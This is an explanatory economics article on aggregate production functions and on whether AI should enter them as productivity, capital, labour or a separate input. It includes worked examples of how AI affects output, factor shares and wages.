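# AI as a Separate Input in Aggregate Production Functions

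## Production functions, factor shares and substitution

An aggregate production function is an equation that gives a whole economy's output from the total quantities of the inputs that went into making it. An input, or factor of production, is anything that firms use to make output and pay for using. Economists have traditionally counted two, capital (machines, buildings, equipment) and labour, and written

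Y = F(K, L)

where Y is output over a year, K the quantity of capital and L the quantity of human labour. Statistical agencies use functions of this kind to break growth into its sources, and economists use them to predict wages, profits and future output. As firms have begun to pay for AI systems alongside staff and machines, some economists have added a third quantity, M, for the AI services that firms use in production, and given it an exponent or weight of its own. Their equations take over nearly all of their algebra from the two-input case.

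### Marginal products and income shares

Nineteenth-century classical economists asked what happens to output when every input grows in the same proportion, as Biddle (2020) recounts in *The Origins of Douglas's Production Function Research Program*. If all inputs double, returns to scale are constant when output exactly doubles, decreasing when it less than doubles, and increasing when it more than doubles. These economists also stated the law of diminishing returns, which says that when one input grows and the others stay fixed, equal additions of that input bring smaller and smaller increases in output.

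An input's marginal product is the extra output from one more unit of it, with the other inputs fixed. For labour, this is the partial derivative ∂Y/∂L. Suppose a firm can hire as many hours as it likes at the going wage w, measured in units of output. The firm gains by hiring another hour as long as that hour adds more than w to output. Each further hour adds a little less than the one before, so the firm stops hiring when the marginal product has fallen to w. By the same reasoning, the rental price of capital, r, equals capital's marginal product.

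An input's factor share is the fraction of total income that goes to pay for it. Labour's share is wL/Y. Put the marginal product in place of w and the share becomes

wL/Y = (∂Y/∂L) · (L/Y)

The right-hand side is the output elasticity of labour, the percentage by which output rises when labour alone rises by one per cent. So in competitive markets an input's income share equals its output elasticity. If labour receives 65 per cent of income, one per cent more hours should raise output by 0.65 per cent. With constant returns to scale, the elasticities add to one and payments to the inputs use up all output, leaving no pure profit.

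Economists use this result because elasticities are hard to observe, while shares can be computed from national accounts. It depends on competition, though. A firm that can price 10 per cent above its marginal cost pays labour a share equal to the elasticity divided by 1.1. Sumner Slichter, an early critic, objected in 1928 that factor prices cannot follow marginal products from moment to moment, because firms obtain land and capital on long contracts and wages are sticky. According to Biddle, neoclassical economists knew that the competitive equilibrium was an abstraction, but thought real markets often came close enough to it for the theory to explain differences in pay. Shares also drift over time. The US labour share was at its lowest level, 52.8 per cent, in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

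### The Cobb–Douglas function

In the spring of 1927 the economist Paul Douglas, then lecturing at Amherst College, plotted three series for American manufacturing from 1899 to 1922: fixed capital, the number of workers, and physical output. Capital had grown fastest and labour slowest. The output curve lay between them, a third to a quarter of the way up from labour towards capital. Douglas (1967), in *Comments on the Cobb-Douglas Production Function*, recalled taking the charts to Charles Cobb, a mathematician at the college, and asking for a function that would measure the effect of each input. Cobb proposed the form that now carries both names, and the two men published it in 1928 as "A Theory of Production":

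Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

A is a multiplier and α is a number between zero and one. Humphrey (1997), in *Algebraic Production Functions and Their Uses Before Cobb-Douglas*, credits J. H. von Thünen and Knut Wicksell with finding this form long before Cobb and Douglas, whose contribution was to fit it to data. Using least squares, they obtained exponents of 0.75 for labour and 0.25 for capital, and a value of 1.01 for A. The formula's predictions differed from actual output by 4.2 per cent on average.

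Differentiating the function gives labour a marginal product of (1 − α) · Y/L. Multiplying by L/Y gives labour's income share, which is 1 − α whatever the quantities of capital and labour. Cobb and Douglas could therefore check their labour exponent of 0.75 against a figure they had not used to fit it. The National Bureau of Economic Research had put labour's share of value added in manufacturing at about 74 per cent for 1909–19. Douglas later gathered about 2,100 observations for the United States and 1,400 for other countries, and the exponents settled near 0.65 for labour and 0.35 for capital. By then the Bureau had also revised its estimate of labour's share down to around 65 per cent.

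How much the early fit proved is debatable. Series that trend upwards will usually correlate with one another even if they are unrelated, and Douglas himself mentioned the taunt that hogs and cattle in Wisconsin would have predicted manufacturing output just as well. He replied that theory links capital and labour, but not pigs, to output, and that the formula also tracked output's short-run deviations from its trend, with a correlation of 0.93. Cobb and Douglas at first assumed constant returns to scale by setting capital's exponent to one minus labour's. At the suggestion of the economist David Durand, Douglas later estimated the two exponents separately and found that they summed to very nearly one.

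Because each factor's share equals a fixed exponent, labour in a Cobb–Douglas economy receives the same fraction of income whether capital is scarce or abundant. Fitting this form to data therefore cannot show whether shares change as capital accumulates, which requires a function that allows them to vary.

### The CES function and the elasticity of substitution

How factor shares respond to a change in relative prices depends on how readily firms swap one input for another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one per cent. If wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the rental price of machines and σ is 0.5, firms raise capital per worker by only about 5 per cent. This is too little to offset the fall in capital's relative price, so capital's income falls relative to labour's. If σ is 2, capital per worker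 rises by about 20 per cent and capital's income rises relative to labour's. If σ is 1, which is the Cobb–Douglas case, the change in quantity exactly offsets the change in price and the shares do not change.

Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow brought a function with any constant σ into general use in a 1961 paper, "Capital-Labor Substitution and Economic Efficiency". The initials CES stand for constant elasticity of substitution:

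Y = A · [a · K^ρ + (1 − a) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here a is a weight between zero and one, and ρ is the substitution parameter, which expresses σ on a different scale. *The Origins of the CES Production Function* (2020) attributes the discovery to several people at about the same time. Embrey (2019), in *On the Benefits of Normalization in Production Functions*, dates the first function with a constant elasticity to work by Dickinson in 1954.

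It takes two lines to show that σ in this formula is the σ of the definition. Competitive firms set the ratio of marginal products equal to the ratio of prices, so

r/w = [a/(1 − a)] · (K/L)^(ρ−1)

Solving for the input ratio, and using 1/(1 − ρ) = σ, gives

K/L = {[a/(1 − a)] · (w/r)}^σ

so a one per cent rise in w/r raises K/L by σ per cent. Multiplying the first line by K/L instead gives the ratio of incomes, rK/wL = [a/(1 − a)] · (K/L)^ρ. When σ is below one, ρ is negative, and the input that becomes relatively abundant loses income share. Economists call such inputs gross complements. When σ is above one, ρ is positive and the abundant input gains share; the inputs are then gross substitutes.

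### Normalisation

The weight a is not generally an income share, although economists often call it the "share parameter", because its value depends on the units in which inputs are measured. Embrey illustrates this with a goldsmith who combines 100 grams of gold at $40 a gram with one month of skilled labour at $4,000. The goldsmith spends $4,000 on each, so gold's true share is one half. With σ = 2, the weight on gold implied by these prices and quantities is 1/11 if gold is measured in grams and 100/101 if it is measured in tonnes. With σ = 0.5, it is 100/101 in grams and 1/10,001 in tonnes. Only in the Cobb–Douglas case (σ = 1) is the weight one half whatever the unit.

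The cure is to divide each input by its quantity at some chosen reference point, usually an observed year or a sample average. Write K₀, L₀ and Y₀ for capital, labour and output at that point:

Y = Y₀ · [s_K · (K/K₀)^ρ + s_L · (L/L₀)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

This is the normalised CES function. At the reference point both ratios equal one, and the output elasticities reduce to s_K and s_L. Under competition, the weights are therefore the income shares at that point, whatever the value of σ or the units of the inputs. (Embrey's printed formula for the elasticity has an extra factor A, which cancels when one takes the derivative.) At other input proportions, the shares move away from the weights in a direction that depends on σ.

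Normalising adds no assumption. As Embrey points out, a CES function without an explicit reference point has a hidden one at one unit of each input, so its location depends on the choice of units. Normalising makes it easier to compare different values of σ. In the 1961 form, changing σ while holding the parameter a fixed also changes output and income shares at the starting point. Normalised functions all pass through the same starting point with the same shares, so any difference between them further out comes from σ alone. Olivier de La Grandville introduced the normalised form in 1989 to prove that an economy grows faster when σ between capital and labour is larger.

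Three familiar functions are limits of the CES form:

- As σ falls to 0, ρ goes to minus infinity. The smaller of the two ratios then dominates the sum, and the function becomes Y = Y₀ · min(K/K₀, L/L₀). These are fixed proportions: one driver to one lorry, and a second lorry adds nothing.
- As σ approaches 1, ρ approaches 0. The logarithm of Y/Y₀ is the logarithm of the bracket divided by ρ, and both of those go to zero. Taking the ratio of their derivatives (l'Hôpital's rule) leaves s_K · ln(K/K₀) + s_L · ln(L/L₀), which is Cobb–Douglas with the income shares as exponents.
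- As σ grows without limit, ρ approaches 1 and the function becomes the plain sum Y = Y₀ · (s_K · K/K₀ + s_L · L/L₀). The inputs are perfect substitutes, and labour can replace capital at a fixed rate for ever.

We can see how much σ matters by starting from output of 100, with shares of 0.35 for capital and 0.65 for labour, and doubling capital while holding labour fixed.

| σ | ρ | Output after capital doubles | Capital's income share afterwards |
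|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | −∞ | 100.0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 121.2 | 0.21 |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 0 | 127.5 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 131.1 | 0.43 |
| ∞ (perfect substitutes) | 1 | 135.0 | 0.52 |

A one per cent rise in capital, by contrast, adds about 0.35 per cent to output in every row except the first. Close to the starting point, the effect of more capital depends almost entirely on the factor shares, but σ matters more as the change gets larger. At σ = 0.5 output never passes 154 however much capital the economy adds, while at σ = 1 or above it has no ceiling. Klump, McAdam and Willman (2004), in *Factor Substitution and Factor Augmenting Technical Progress in the US*, estimated a σ significantly below one for capital and labour in the United States, which would place the American economy between the first and third rows.

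### Total factor productivity and growth accounting

Output can also grow with no change in K or L. The multiplier A in the functions above, or Y₀ in the normalised version, captures that growth. Economists call A total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the measured inputs do not account for. A rise in A increases output by the same percentage at every mix of inputs.

An improvement may instead work through one input. Multiplying hours of labour by an efficiency term E_H and capital by E_K gives Y = F(E_K · K, E_H · L). Economists call a rise in E_H labour-augmenting, because it has the same effect on output as extra hours. Klump and colleagues used a CES function, which let them estimate labour and capital augmentation separately. In a Cobb–Douglas function with a labour exponent of 0.65, a 10 per cent rise in E_H raises output by 6.4 per cent, and so does a 6.4 per cent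 rise in A, so economists cannot distinguish the two using data on output, inputs and shares. They can when σ differs from one, because a rise in E_H then shifts the income shares and a rise in A does not.

Solow turned the production function into an accounting method in 1957. Let output be A · F(K, L), take the growth rate of both sides, and replace the output elasticities with income shares, as competition allows:

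growth of Y = s_K · (growth of K) + s_L · (growth of L) + growth of A

Every term here except the last is measurable, so the growth of A can be calculated as the remainder, called the "Solow residual". The method does not require a particular functional form or a value for σ, provided the changes are small or the shares are updated as they change.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports that in the American private nonfarm business sector in 2025, output grew by 2.6 per cent, capital input by 2.7 per cent and labour input by 1.1 per cent. The Bureau put the growth of the two inputs combined at 1.7 per cent, which implies a capital share of about 0.375, since 0.375 × 2.7 + 0.625 × 1.1 = 1.7. (Because the figures are rounded, any share from about 0.31 to 0.44 would fit.) Capital therefore contributed about 1.0 percentage point of growth and labour about 0.7.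 That leaves 0.9 for TFP, compared with the published 0.8; the difference is due to rounding.

The residual depends on how carefully statisticians measure the inputs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics sorts hours by workers' age, education and sex and weights each group by its median wage, so a shift towards better-paid kinds of worker counts as more labour rather than higher TFP. Douglas's capital series included machines standing idle in a slump, so his formula predicted too much output in depression years. In a growth account, the same flaw would look like a fall in productivity.

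### An illustrative economy

The same arithmetic extends to three inputs, and an economy with round numbers makes the cases easy to compare. Output at the reference point is 100. Capital's income share is 0.35, labour's is 0.60 and that of AI input, M, is 0.05. The first two are close to the exponents Douglas arrived at, with AI's 0.05 taken out of labour's 0.65, and they leave labour somewhat better off than the latest American figure does. The 0.05 is not an estimate of anything; it is a number chosen for illustration. With constant returns to scale and competitive pricing, the economy can be written as

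Y = 100 · F(K/K₀, L/L₀, M/M₀), with F(1, 1, 1) = 1

At the starting point workers receive 60, the owners of conventional capital 35, and whoever supplies the AI input 5.

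## Whether AI is capital, labour, technology or a factor of its own

AI suppliers receive 5 out of 100 in the illustrative economy because its equation has a term for them. Many economists leave out that term and instead let AI raise productivity, count AI systems in the capital stock, or add AI's work to people's work. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, argues that AI is capital, synthetic labour, infrastructure and a general-purpose technology all at once. The technology may be all of these, but an equation can count a payment for AI only once, and where an economist puts it affects what the equation predicts for output and wages.

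### Four places for AI in the equation

The smallest change keeps capital and labour as the only inputs and lets AI raise total factor productivity:

Y = A(M) · F(K, L)

If AI is treated as technology, it adds the same percentage to output whatever the mix of people and machines, and its suppliers earn nothing. Growth accounts treat AI this way by default when statisticians do not count it as an input. If AI input in the illustrative economy grows by 10 per cent while hours and machines stay the same, output rises by about 0.5 per cent, and an account that lists only capital and labour records all of that rise as total factor productivity (TFP). Farach, Cambon and Spataro (2025), in *Evolving the Productivity Equation*, compare this to judging a car by a single gauge that rises without showing whether the engine, the fuel or the tyres made the difference.

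*Forecasting AI-Era Productivity* (2026) defends this placement. It argues that AI cannot be an independent variable in production and works only by augmenting people, to a degree that depends on their abilities. That is true of some uses of AI, but it is a weak reason for dropping M. Lorries need drivers, and economists still count them as capital. If AI is useless without people, the equation can keep M and make output zero when L is zero.

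The next option is to add AI to the capital stock:

Y = F(K + pM, L)

where p converts a unit of AI into its equivalent in conventional capital. Acemoglu's 2024 model treats AI as ordinary capital, according to Kurniady (2025), in *Total Output of the Future*, and in the 2017 model of Aghion, Jones and Jones capital performs the fraction β of tasks that firms have automated. In the simple sum above, AI replaces people exactly as readily as buildings and lathes do. With σ below one, as Klump and colleagues estimated for capital and labour, an economist who files AI under K has therefore already assumed that more AI will raise labour's share.

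Other economists add AI to labour. The strongest version makes AI and people perfect substitutes, Y = F(K, L + eM), where e is the number of hours of human work that one unit of AI replaces. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) does this for one of its three kinds of labour; the other two are people who work alongside AI and people who build it. A looser version groups the two inputs without adding them up:

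Y = F(K, G(L, M))

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) uses this form. Its K covers all machines that perform physical actions, and its G combines the instructions that people and AI give to those machines. In the illustrative economy the combined group earns 0.65 of income. That share could stay constant while the workers' part fell from 0.60 to 0.30, so tracking the group's share alone would not reveal the fall.

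The remaining option is to give AI its own term, M, in the production function Y = F(K, L, M). *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* (2026) uses a CES function with separate terms for traditional capital, labour and AI-specific capital, which consists of clusters of AI chips, data centres and proprietary model weights. A single elasticity covers all three pairs, so AI replaces a machine as readily as it replaces a person. Economists who give AI a separate term therefore still have to make assumptions about substitution.

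### A test for merging AI with another input

Two inputs can share one term in a production function exactly when their marginal rate of substitution meets a condition that Wassily Leontief stated in 1947 and Brown (1980) sets out in *The Measurement of Capital Aggregates*. The marginal rate of substitution is the amount of one input that a firm can give up for one more unit of another without losing output, and it equals the ratio of the two marginal products.

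- AI can go into K if (∂Y/∂M)/(∂Y/∂K) does not depend on L. The function then has the form Y = H(C(K, M), L).
- AI can go into L if (∂Y/∂M)/(∂Y/∂L) does not depend on K. The function then has the form Y = H(K, G(L, M)).

The condition, called weak separability, is necessary and sufficient for functions with the usual curvature. Goldman and Uzawa proved a version for any number of groups in 1964, and *Revisiting the Identification of the Conduct Parameter in Homogeneous Goods Markets* (2024) restates it.

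A firm can treat machines and AI agents as one input if the number of workers does not affect how the two trade off. An example from Brown can be applied to AI. Suppose that with ten workers, a firm gets the same output from three machines and one AI agent as from two machines and three agents. If the two combinations still produce the same output as each other after the firm hires ten more workers, and this holds for every such pair, the condition is met. Brown also recounts Solow's clearest case of a valid merger, in which two kinds of generating equipment make electricity and only the electricity is combined with labour. Generating capacity can therefore stand for both kinds of equipment.

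Differentiating the common functional forms gives these results:

| Form of the function | Does L affect the K–M trade-off? | Does K affect the L–M trade-off? | AI can merge with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobb–Douglas in K, L and M, or CES with one elasticity | No | No | Either |
| L and M grouped, K outside, two different elasticities | Yes | No | L |
| K and M grouped, L outside, two different elasticities | No | Yes | K |

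The effect can be large in the second row. In the illustrative economy, where σ = 2 between people and AI and σ = 0.5 between that pair and capital, doubling the hours people work cuts the amount of capital that a unit of AI can replace by 62 per cent, because more people are available to do the work AI does and capital has become relatively scarcer. No fixed conversion rate p could therefore convert AI into an equivalent amount of capital here.

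The first row is harder to reconcile with treating AI as a separate factor. The function in *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* gives AI its own term, but its form also allows AI to be combined with either capital or labour. Fitting such a function therefore cannot show which of the two AI belongs with.

A separate term for AI is necessary when its trade-off with capital depends on the amount of labour and its trade-off with labour depends on the amount of capital. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) uses a production function of this kind, which includes a stock of capital specific to newly automated tasks. While that stock is small, people still do some of the same tasks, and the new capital and labour are perfect substitutes. Once the stock is large enough, firms also use it for tasks that ordinary capital already does, and it becomes a perfect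 substitute for ordinary capital. The new capital can't be combined with either labour or ordinary capital over the whole range, so the function must include all three quantities.

Real inputs seldom pass the test exactly. Solow thought the condition would rarely hold even approximately, and Brown gives the example of bulldozers and trucks, whose trade-off probably depends on the number of workers. Checking the condition also requires data on physical quantities, which statisticians lack for most capital goods. Felipe and Fisher (2003), in *Aggregation in Production Functions*, call the problems of aggregation insurmountable. Since K and L are also doubtful sums, it would be odd to hold M to a standard that neither meets.

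### The case for a separate factor

Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, start from AI's role in production, which is to perform tasks that would otherwise require people. Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, explain why AI can automate work that earlier software could not. Programmers could automate only work they could write down as rules, whereas AI learns from examples and can pick up the tacit knowledge that experts use but cannot state.

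The next premise concerns where the input comes from. A firm can invest in AI, own it and add to it, but it cannot own its staff or manufacture more of them. Farach and colleagues add that once developers have trained a model, they can copy it at almost no cost and rent it out under licence. AI earns no wage either, so what it produces is a return to its owner. Edhan and Hellman conclude that "artificial labour is labour-like in production but capital-like in accumulation", and they give it a variable of its own. With M for that variable, their benchmark function is

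Y = K^α · [(1 − β) · a^θ · L^ρ + β · M^ρ]^((1−α)/ρ), with ρ between 0 and 1

Here β is the automated share of tasks and a^θ measures how far AI raises the productivity of people in the tasks that remain theirs. The rate at which AI and people replace each other is

(∂Y/∂M)/(∂Y/∂L) = [β / ((1 − β) · a^θ)] · (M/L)^(ρ−1)

The rate at which AI substitutes for labour does not depend on capital, so AI and labour can be merged into one input. The paper's production function therefore gives no reason to treat AI as a third factor, and the reason has to come from accumulation. Owners of AI save out of its earnings and can build more of it, which matters for the paper's main question of when automation can pay for its own expansion without workers' savings.

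Farach and colleagues, who work for Microsoft, a seller of AI systems, call the new input "digital labor" and also appeal to the precedent of human capital. Gary Becker and Theodore Schultz met resistance in the middle of the twentieth century when they argued that skills were a kind of capital. In 1992 Mankiw, Romer and Weil gave human capital its own term in a growth model, which then explained differences between countries much better. They used school enrolment figures for that term, whereas Farach and colleagues do not estimate how much digital labor there is.

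### Replies

Software and robots perform tasks too, and economists classify both as capital. Much of what Farach and colleagues list as distinctive about digital labour also describes ordinary software, which has no physical form, costs almost nothing to copy and goes out of date quickly. They also point out that AI can improve with use, whereas a lathe wears out. Much of that improvement, however, comes from developers paying to train new versions, which is investment. In Edhan and Hellman's own benchmark, the stocks of capital and artificial labour both grow by investment less depreciation.

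A sceptic can fairly call AI a capital good, but that does not settle where it goes in the production function, because the merging test depends on how inputs substitute for one another. Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, describes AI as a capital stock distinct from physical capital, partly because national accounts increasingly measure software and databases separately. In Yango's model, however, AI capital can take over tasks from labour, and the elasticity of substitution between the two determines whether wages rise or fall. Edhan and Hellman give much the same role to an input they call artificial labour.

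The objection about measurement is harder to answer. Write the illustrative economy in Cobb–Douglas form and regroup the terms:

Y = (A · M^0.05) · K^0.35 · L^0.60

If nobody measures M, economists can observe only the product in brackets and are again left with an unexplained residual. Farach and colleagues suggest that firms track the output of their AI systems, such as customer queries resolved. That would help a manager judge one system, but an aggregate M also has to add a call centre's queries to a laboratory's code, which requires prices or a common unit.

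### Agents and tools

Ide and Talamàs distinguish AI that can do a job from AI that can only help a person do it. In their model, each person has knowledge z, between 0 and 1, and takes on a problem of random difficulty on the same scale. Someone whose knowledge exceeds the difficulty produces one unit of output. Someone who fails can ask a more knowledgeable "solver", who spends a fraction h of their working time on each request. An AI agent needs one unit of compute and has knowledge z_AI. Autonomous agents can take on problems themselves or act as solvers, while non-autonomous agents, or "co-pilots", can only act as solvers.

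One of their illustrations uses h = 0.5 and z_AI = 0.85. With these values, one co-pilot has time to help 2.5 workers with z = 0.2. Each of these workers solves a fifth of the problems alone and 85 per cent with the co-pilot's help, so their combined output rises from 0.5 to about 2.1. An additional agent with nobody to help produces 0.85 if it is autonomous and nothing if it is a co-pilot.

This difference also affects prices. Ide and Talamàs assume that compute is abundant relative to people's time. Renting a unit of compute then costs z_AI when agents are autonomous and nothing when they are only co-pilots, because in that case some compute stands idle. A tool can therefore raise output substantially while AI's income share is zero. Growiec and colleagues get a similar result with a CES function, in which AI's share tends to zero if AI and people are gross complements and AI grows faster.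 Firms do currently pay for AI tools, so AI's share is not zero today, but these results show that its share can be a poor measure of its total contribution.

Total output is higher with autonomous agents than with co-pilots. The least knowledgeable workers do better with co-pilots, which help them without competing for their work, and the most knowledgeable do better with autonomous agents that they can supervise. A production function can naturally represent a co-pilot as a rise in the efficiency of labour, E_H, and an autonomous agent as a quantity M. Edhan and Hellman's function can represent both, co-pilots through a^θ and autonomous agents through M.

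### Hard cases

A coding assistant is close to a pure tool, and Ide and Talamàs give GitHub Copilot as an example. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models such systems without a term for AI. It divides labour into manual work and checking AI's output, and combines the two with capital. This suits an assistant that costs little compared with a programmer's salary. Once AI makes up a sizeable part of the cost of writing software, an equation without M wrongly attributes the supplier's income to the other inputs.

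An AI agent that completes jobs alone should be counted as labour, but only alongside the workers it replaces. Ide and Talamàs cite the payments company Klarna, which automated more than 700 customer service roles with OpenAI's models. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, AI replaces one group of workers at a fixed rate and works alongside another. Adding the agents to total labour hours would treat both groups alike, so economists have to split L into the two groups before adding the agents to the one they replace.

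A model does the same thing in production whether a firm pays for it per request or runs it on its own servers, so M can be the same in both cases. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) treats AI in developing economies as an input that firms import each period and that does not accumulate as a stock. The arrangement does affect who gets the income. If the illustrative economy imported all its AI, 5 of its 100 would go abroad and residents would keep 95. National accounts, which treat bought-in services as intermediate inputs, would likewise subtract the 5 from GDP.

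Growiec and colleagues put a robot's body and the chips that run it in K, and the AI that directs it in G. *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* counts chips, data centres and model weights as AI capital. The two definitions would give different income shares for AI in the same economy. An economist who counted chips in K and then priced AI services at their full rental cost would count the chips twice. Robots differ from software agents in how they improve. Ide and Talamàs note that manufacturers build physical machines for particular settings, so old and new vintages work side by side, whereas compute can switch to better software at once.

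Duplicating an AI agent's file a thousand times costs almost nothing, but in Ide and Talamàs's model every working agent takes up a unit of compute. A thousand copies therefore do a thousand agents' work only if there are a thousand units to run them on. Copies that share the original's chips do not increase M. Unlike a thousand new workers, the copies all have the same knowledge, and they compete most directly with people at that level of knowledge. Where statisticians weight people's hours by wages, the equivalent weight for the copies would be the rent on their compute.

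## AI in a Cobb-Douglas function

Economists who add AI to a Cobb–Douglas function do it in two ways, and the equations look similar enough that people confuse them. One gives AI an exponent of its own:

Y = A · K^α · M^γ · L^(1−α−γ)

The other adds AI's work to people's work and gives the sum a single exponent:

Y = A · K^α · (E_H·L + E_A·M)^(1−α)

E_H and E_A are multipliers that turn hours of labour and units of AI input into a common measure of effective work. More AI always raises wages in the separate-exponent form, but in the additive form it lowers them unless capital grows at least as fast as total effective work.

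### AI with its own exponent

In the separate-exponent form, AI's marginal product is γ·Y/M and capital's is α·Y/K. Competitive firms set the ratio of marginal products equal to the ratio of prices, so if q is the price of a unit of AI,

r/q = (α/γ) · (M/K)

If AI becomes one per cent cheaper relative to machines, firms use one per cent more AI per machine. The same is true of AI and people, and of machines and people, so the elasticity of substitution σ is 1 between every pair of inputs. AI suppliers earn a fixed fraction γ of output however much AI there is, just as workers earn a fixed fraction in the two-input function.

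The wage is (1−α−γ)·Y/L, so with hours unchanged it moves in proportion to output. Output rises with M, so adding AI cannot make workers worse off. In the illustrative economy, where α is 0.35 and γ is 0.05, a tenfold rise in M multiplies output by 10^0.05, or 1.122, a gain of about 12 per cent. Workers' income rises from 60 to 67.3, capital owners' from 35 to 39.3 and AI suppliers' from 5 to 5.6. The suppliers now provide ten times as much AI for 5.6, so the price of a unit has fallen by 89 per cent.

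The Cobb-Douglas form implies that output is zero when M is zero, however many people and machines there are, yet the American economy of 1950 had no AI input and plenty of output. Output is still too low when M is slightly above zero. With a millionth of the reference quantity of AI, and the same workers and machines, the illustrative economy would produce only 50. Growth accounting with this form would attribute infinite growth to AI over the years in which AI went from nothing to something.

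One defence is that the function only approximates the economy near its reference point. That is reasonable for a change of 10 or 20 per cent in M, but economists who use the form usually want to know about much larger changes. Human capital, which Farach and colleagues cite as a precedent for a separate factor, is not a good defence either. The 1992 growth model they have in mind puts human capital in the place of M in a Cobb–Douglas function, but no country has ever had a workforce with no skills at all, so the model never had to hold at zero.

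Qian and Liu (2025), in *Socio-Economic Model of AI Agents*, avoid the problem by writing one Cobb–Douglas function for people and another for AI agents, then adding the two outputs. If there are no agents, the human output remains. Their estimate for China, however, depends heavily on their other assumptions. They fix human efficiency at its 2010 level and attribute to AI agents any 2019 output that the human function does not account for, so the AI term includes nearly a decade of ordinary productivity growth. This method implies that agents produced around two fifths of China's GDP in 2019, before the generative AI boom.

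### More AI or a larger exponent

Raising M means that firms use more AI, while raising γ represents a change in technology that makes output respond more strongly to AI and, with constant returns to scale, less strongly to people. In the normalised illustrative economy, raising γ from 0.05 to 0.10 with M at its starting quantity leaves output at 100 and moves 5 units of income from workers to AI suppliers. If M has already grown tenfold, the same change in γ raises output from 112.2 to 125.9, and workers' income rises from 67.3 to 69.2 even though their share falls from 0.60 to 0.55.

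Without normalisation, the effect of γ on output depends on units. Raising γ by 0.05 multiplies output by (M/L)^0.05. Suppose an economy uses a million hours of labour. This increase in γ lowers output by 29 per cent if an economist records the AI input as a thousand agents, but doubles output if the economist records the same input as a trillion tokens (the chunks of text that language models process).

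Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI*, conflates the two changes. The model gives separate exponents to human labour, AGI (artificial general intelligence, here AI that works without human oversight) labour, human-owned capital and AGI-owned capital. Stiefenhofer concludes from it that AGI gradually takes income from people and pushes wages down. With fixed exponents, however, AGI's share of income is constant and more AGI raises the human wage. The "power shift" index meant to track the transition is also constant, so its normalised version is undefined, because it divides by the gap between the index's highest and lowest values, which is zero. The predicted fall in wages comes from letting the AGI exponents rise relative to the human ones, and the model does not explain why they would. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) makes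 the change of exponents explicit, proposing that AGI could adjust the elasticities "in real time".

Edhan and Hellman treat this more carefully, using a function with a weight β for the automated share of tasks. Raising β increases output only if artificial labour, M, exceeds a^(θ/ρ)·L, which is human labour, L, adjusted for AI's help to the people who remain. Below that threshold, giving AI more tasks spreads scarce artificial labour over too much work, so output falls even though AI's share of income rises. Raising M in the same function always increases output.

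### AI added to labour

The additive form makes AI and people perfect substitutes. When M is zero, it reduces to the ordinary two-input function, so it can also describe an economy without AI, such as that of 1950. If α is 0.35, E_H·L is 100, E_A·M is 10, and A is set so that output starts at 100, AI earns 5.9 per cent of income, close to its share in the illustrative economy.

A tenfold rise in M raises effective labour from 110 to 200, a factor of 1.818. If capital does not change, output rises by a factor of 1.818^0.65, or 1.475. The wage equals (1−α)·E_H·Y divided by effective labour, so it falls to 1.818^(−0.35), or 0.811, of its original level. If capital grows in proportion to effective labour, output rises by 82 per cent and the wage does not change.

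| | Before | M tenfold, K fixed | M tenfold, K up 82% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 147.5 | 181.8 |
| Workers' income | 59.1 | 47.9 | 59.1 |
| AI suppliers' income | 5.9 | 47.9 | 59.1 |
| Capital owners' income | 35.0 | 51.6 | 63.6 |

The separate-exponent form gave 12 per cent for the same tenfold rise, or 15 per cent if AI starts with 5.9 per cent of income there too. Letting capital grow until its rental price returns to its old level raises the 12 per cent to 19 per cent. Most of the gap between the two forms therefore comes from the assumed elasticity of substitution (σ) between people and AI, which is 1 in the separate-exponent form and infinite in the additive form. Values in between need a CES function. If a^θ is one, Edhan and Hellman's function becomes the separate-exponent form as ρ approaches 0 and the additive form as ρ approaches 1.

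The two forms also imply different prices, which are easier to observe than σ. In the additive form, a unit of AI costs E_A/E_H times as much as an hour of labour, so the tenfold rise, with capital fixed, lowers both the price of AI and the wage by 19 per cent. In the separate-exponent form, it lowers the price of AI by 89 per cent and raises the wage. If AI keeps getting cheaper relative to the wage of people who do the same work, and firms keep using both for it, then either the additive form is wrong for that work or E_A has fallen relative to E_H.

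The additive form also has an awkward extreme, in which people are dispensable. If the economy in the table lost every worker after the tenfold rise in M, with capital unchanged, it would still produce 94.

### Which column applies

With capital fixed, the rental price of machines rises by 47 per cent, which gives investors a reason to build more of them. An objection from Heer and Irmen (2019), in *Automation, Economic Growth, and the Labor Share*, suggests where this stops. They were answering Prettner (2017), in *A Note on the Implications of Automation for Economic Growth*, whose growth model has automation capital that substitutes perfectly for labour and traditional capital that does not. Heer and Irmen point out that savers can put their money into either kind, so both must earn the same return. They think that ignoring this invalidates Prettner's main results. Applied to the additive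 form, the condition is

α·Y/K = (1−α)·E_A·Y/(E_H·L + E_A·M)

if the two kinds of capital cost the same per unit and wear out at the same rate. Y cancels, and K becomes a fixed multiple of effective labour. That is the right-hand column, with the wage back at its old level. The 19 per cent fall is then a feature of the transition, and how long it lasts depends on how fast people can build factories and power lines. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use a different kind of model, but they too have capital responding only partially between now and 2030.

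Wages could fall during the transition. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay by Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, also uses the additive form. It contrasts the world's stock of computing power, which doubles every few years, with the American railway network, which would be extremely hard to double. It acknowledges that AI may also raise A. In the table's middle column, A would have to rise by 23 per cent to offset the fall in the wage.

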